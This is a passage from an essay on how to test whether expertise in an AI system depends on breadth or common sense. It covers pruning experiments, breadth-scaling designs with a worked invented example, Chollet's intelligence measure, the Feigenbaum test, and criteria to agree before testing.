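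So the second patient adds little to the case against the strong form. Many people have common sense but can't play chess, which shows only that common sense isn't enough. An expert who lacks breadth is more informative. Even if the reduced-capacity explanation is right, half of the general capacity was enough for that expert's skill, so the skill doesn't require all of it.

If two abilities always disappear together, one may depend on the other, or they may rely on neighbouring parts of the brain that the same stroke tends to damage.

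### Taking general ability away from an expert

The composer Shebalin lost much of his language to strokes but kept his skill at composing. In a neural network, researchers can choose which ability to remove and repeat the experiment. If a skill survives, the network doesn't need the missing ability to perform it, though it may have needed that ability to learn it.

Researchers first have to make sure that the general ability is gone. After pruning a network, Michaud and colleagues trained it for another 1,000 steps on the skill they wanted to keep. That was too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so if it came back, some of the machinery for it must have survived. The same check could be used for general ability. If a pruned medical model can reason about everyday life again after very little retraining, the pruning only hid that ability.

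If a skill collapses when general ability is removed, it may have depended on that ability, or the removal may have damaged the skill directly because the two shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues found that the amount of overlap varied a great deal between networks that differed only in their random starting point, so the test needs more than one network. It would also help to compare the effects of removing different kinds of knowledge. If removing a medical model's knowledge of cookery harms its diagnoses as much as removing its knowledge of how people behave, the harm probably comes from the removal itself.

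### Varying the breadth of training

The most informative design trains many systems that differ only in breadth. Let *P*(*b*, *d*, *c*) be a system's performance in the domain when it has had breadth *b*, an amount *d* of data from the domain, and an amount *c* of computation. Let *E* be the score that counts as expert. The claim that breadth is necessary says that there is some level of breadth *b*\* such that

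*P*(*b*, *d*, *c*) < *E* for every *b* below *b*\*, whatever *d* and *c* are

The claim that breadth is helpful says only that a broader system does better with the same data and computation:

*P*(*b*₂, *d*, *c*) > *P*(*b*₁, *d*, *c*) whenever *b*₂ > *b*₁

An invented example shows how breadth can help without being necessary. Suppose that performance out of 100 follows the formula

*P* = 100 − 40 ÷ ((1 + *b*) × √*d*) − 20 ÷ *c*

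where *d* is in millions of examples, and that an expert scores at least 90. With *c* = 4, the formula gives these scores:

| Breadth | 1 million examples | 4 million | 16 million | 64 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (domain only) | 55 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| 1 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 85 | 90 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Breadth helps in every column. At breadth 3, a system becomes an expert with 4 million examples, while a system trained only on the domain needs 64 million. But the narrow system still becomes an expert, so breadth isn't necessary. A team with only 16 million examples would see every narrow system fail and might wrongly conclude that breadth is necessary. The amount of computation can also mislead them. With *c* = 2, the last term is 10, so no system reaches 90, however broad it is.

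If breadth were necessary, the scores in the top row would stop rising somewhere below 90. They might be 55, 70, 70 and 70. With 1 million examples, a narrow system would score 55 whether or not breadth was necessary, so a small experiment couldn't settle the question. Researchers need to test several amounts of data and computation to see whether performance is still rising. Even if the scores level off, that only suggests breadth is necessary, because a better training method might raise them.

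The parity experiment came close to this design, but its narrowly trained networks probably saw more examples of the target task than the broadly trained ones. None of the narrow networks learned the task, which is stronger evidence that the added tasks helped than the same result with equal data would have been. It doesn't show that the added tasks were necessary, because nobody knows whether the narrow networks would have learned the target task from a trillion examples.

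With real text, breadth and domain data are hard to separate. General web text includes medical pages, so adding it to a medical model's training also adds medicine. Researchers would have to filter out those pages, and remove everyday content, such as descriptions of people falling off ladders, from the medical text. They would also need to train the narrow and broad models with equal computation, perhaps by repeating the medical text for the narrow model, though models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

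Researchers can't deprive children of common sense as an experiment, so studies of people have to use differences that already exist. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* explains how a scatterplot should look if an ability is necessary for a skill. With the ability on the horizontal axis and the skill on the vertical one, the upper left corner should be empty, because nobody has much of the skill with little of the ability. According to *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, the psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for creativity in this sense, but not sufficient.

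An ordinary correlation can also leave that corner empty. Suppose an ability and a skill are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and neither is necessary for the other. Among people at least two standard deviations below average in the ability, fewer than one in 3,000 would be at least two standard deviations above average in the skill. A sample of 1,384 people would include only about 30 with so little of the ability, so the corner would almost certainly be empty.

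Sorjonen and colleagues therefore compare the real data with 1,000 simulated data sets that have the same correlation but no necessity. They reanalysed a study of 1,384 French workers in which traits such as openness to experience had appeared necessary for creativity at work. In every case, the empty corner was smaller than expected from the correlation alone. This doesn't prove that the traits are unnecessary, but it removes the study's grounds for calling them necessary.

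### Cases at the edge of the domain

MYCIN did well on meningitis and gave fatal advice for cholera. Researchers can look for such failures by testing a system on cases that practitioners meet but its builders probably didn't expect. People who didn't help build the system should choose the cases. Human experts should attempt the same cases, since they also make mistakes when something unusual happens.

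If a narrow system copes as well as the experts do, the counterexample covers the whole domain as practitioners understand it, not just a convenient part. If it fails, it may lack common sense or just some facts about the domain, and repairing the failures can help show which. Suppose a medical program fails on 40 of 100 unusual cases, and specialists add rules to correct all 40, then test it on 100 new cases. If it fails on 8, somebody could probably finish listing the missing knowledge. If it fails on 38, the exceptions may have no end, as Bar-Hillel expected in translation.

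The score should also distinguish confident wrong answers from refusals, which are much safer.

### Working without the human

MYCIN relied on a physician to recognise the cases it couldn't handle. One can test how much such help matters by removing it. If the program still performs at expert level on everything a practitioner would face, its performance doesn't depend on a human helper's broader knowledge.

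If the program fails without a person's help, researchers can find out what the person was contributing by pairing it with different people. One group of patients could get the program alone, another the program with a sensible adult who knows no medicine, and a third the program with a physician. The patients should be actors or past cases, because the program alone could harm real patients. If the sensible adult helps as much as the physician does, the program probably lacked common sense, whereas if only the physician helps, it probably lacked medical knowledge.

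The test should treat the program and its human competitors alike. Doctors rely on nurses, receptionists and laboratory staff, so a program shouldn't fail for needing someone to take a blood sample. Researchers should remove only the help that a human expert would do without.

### Controlling for built-in knowledge and practice

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at handling new situations. They can build the knowledge in, as Deep Blue's team did, or provide unlimited practice. He imagines a program that stores situations with a good response to each, then handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. The program barely generalises, but with enough examples it could master any video game.

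OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet's subject is intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly

intelligence = skill × difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

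which he averages over many tasks. Difficulty here means how far the test departs from the practice. Suppose a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the test then asks about −0.1 and the right answer is "true", the rule fails. A learner that remembered both examples and went by the nearer one would have got it right.

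Chollet measures difficulty by comparing the shortest program that does well on the practice with the shortest program that passes the test. The difficulty is the fraction of the second program that the first doesn't provide. If the passing program is 1,000 symbols long and the practice program provides all but 300 of them, the difficulty is 0.3.

Skill that comes from extensive training or built-in knowledge still counts as expertise, as long as it holds up across the domain. Chollet says that chess draws on general abilities in humans but doesn't require them. His controls for practice and built-in knowledge matter when we compare a broad system with a narrow one. The broad system may win because it had more practice in the domain, or the narrow one may win because its designers built in part of the solution, and we would learn little about breadth from either result.

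Since nobody can measure built-in knowledge exactly, Chollet recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. The tester then picks a skill level that both can reach and measures how much experience each needs to get there. Neither the systems nor their developers should know the test tasks in advance.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise separates a system's score at one moment from how fast the score rises with experience. A program with a very high score may be unable to learn anything, so a test of whether experts need a general ability to learn must give an expert unfamiliar tasks and time to practise them.

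### The Feigenbaum test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Feigenbaum thought this mainly tested breadth, and in 2003 he proposed a version that would test the depth of a machine's reasoning in one field.

The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine competes with a member of the US National Academy, and another member from the same field acts as judge. The judge doesn't know which is the machine, and can pose problems or ask for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The machine succeeds if at least one of the three judges can't reliably tell it from the human.

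That rule is lenient unless the judges play many rounds. Suppose each judge plays ten and can correctly identify the machine 70% of the time. A judge must be right at least nine times to show, at the usual 5% level, that he isn't guessing, and he has only about a 15% chance of that. The machine would almost certainly succeed with at least one of the three judges. Over 100 rounds, each judge would need 59 correct answers and would nearly always get them. Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game to improve the statistics.

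The test doesn't fully isolate narrow expertise, because a conversation between colleagues can turn to almost anything. An astrophysicist might ask why a rival group rushed out its results, or say that a theory is held together with string. Feigenbaum allowed for this by letting the organisers restrict the conversation to the field's jargon. That would exclude most of ordinary life, but probably not all of it, because a scientist trying to explain a strange measurement may have to consider whether a tired technician mislabelled a sample.

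A machine can also fail for reasons other than a lack of expertise. Feigenbaum notes that a computer far more intelligent than any human would be easy to identify as a machine, since it would offer theories no human had reached. AlphaFold would be even easier to identify because it can't converse.

Passing might not prove expertise either. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a similar test taken by Collins himself, a sociologist who had been immersed in that field since 1972. A professor set eight technical questions, and Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists. Yet he told Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, "I can talk it, but I can't do it." In the Scientific American interview *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, he describes an experiment in which colour-blind people answered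 questions about colour so well that a questioner with normal colour vision couldn't pick them out. They had spent their lives among people who talk about colour, but that doesn't help them distinguish the colours they confuse.

A better test of expertise would ask both players to do the work, for example by analysing new data, and have judges rate the results without knowing who produced them. The specialists in the MYCIN trial rated results this way, so it didn't matter whether the program sounded like a doctor. To learn whether expertise needs breadth, researchers would also have to measure the machine's abilities outside the field, since a machine that passes might be a general language model.

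### Traps, and how to avoid them

Researchers can bias a test by choosing a domain that favors the answer they want, such as chess if they want expertise to be narrow or translation if they want it to be broad. Wang argues that any selection of problems biases a test of intelligence, so no single test can settle how intelligent a system is. To say what most domains require, researchers should draw domains at random from a list, such as a census of occupations, before they know how the systems perform.

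Critics can also move the threshold for "expert", as Papert complained they did with intelligence. Chollet partly defends them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so playing it well shows that a person had the general intelligence to learn it, but it doesn't show this about a machine that got its skill another way. This gives critics a reason to change their minds about what chess shows, but not to raise the score that counts as expert play. The fairest way to set that score is to give accomplished practitioners the same test.

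Test questions may have appeared in a system's training data. This probably favours broad systems, because the more text a model is trained on, the more likely that text is to include the answers. To avoid this, researchers can write new questions after training has finished and keep them private, or use questions whose answers haven't been published, as CASP does with protein structures.

The remaining mistake is to treat failure with limited data and computation as proof of impossibility, as the team with only 16 million examples might do. Such a team should report that narrow training failed with the amounts it used, and say whether performance was still rising.

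Both sides can protect themselves by agreeing in advance what would refute each form of the claim.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | What to settle beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every domain requires a coextensive foundation | In any domain, a system performs at expert level unaided and does badly on a broad test | The expert score, and how low a score on the broad test counts as lacking breadth |
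| Medicine requires one | Such a system succeeds with a random sample of patients | Which patients and tasks count as medicine, and who chooses them |
| Expertise requires common sense | An expert in any domain fails a test of everyday reasoning | The everyday test, with questions the system hasn't seen |
| Expertise requires a general ability to learn | An expert doesn't improve with practice at unfamiliar tasks | The tasks and the amount of practice |
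| Breadth makes expertise cheaper | A narrow system reaches the same score at no greater cost | Which costs count, including a share of the cost of general training |

The second row prevents either side from choosing only easy or only hopeless cases once the results are in. Fixing the expert score in advance prevents anyone from raising it after a program reaches it. The last row needs the most argument, because both sides have to agree on how to count the cost of a general model. None of the rows counts a narrow system's failure as a refutation, so nobody can claim one just because a project ran out of budget.

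Hofstadter's prediction about chess programs came close to meeting this standard, which is why he could see that it had failed.
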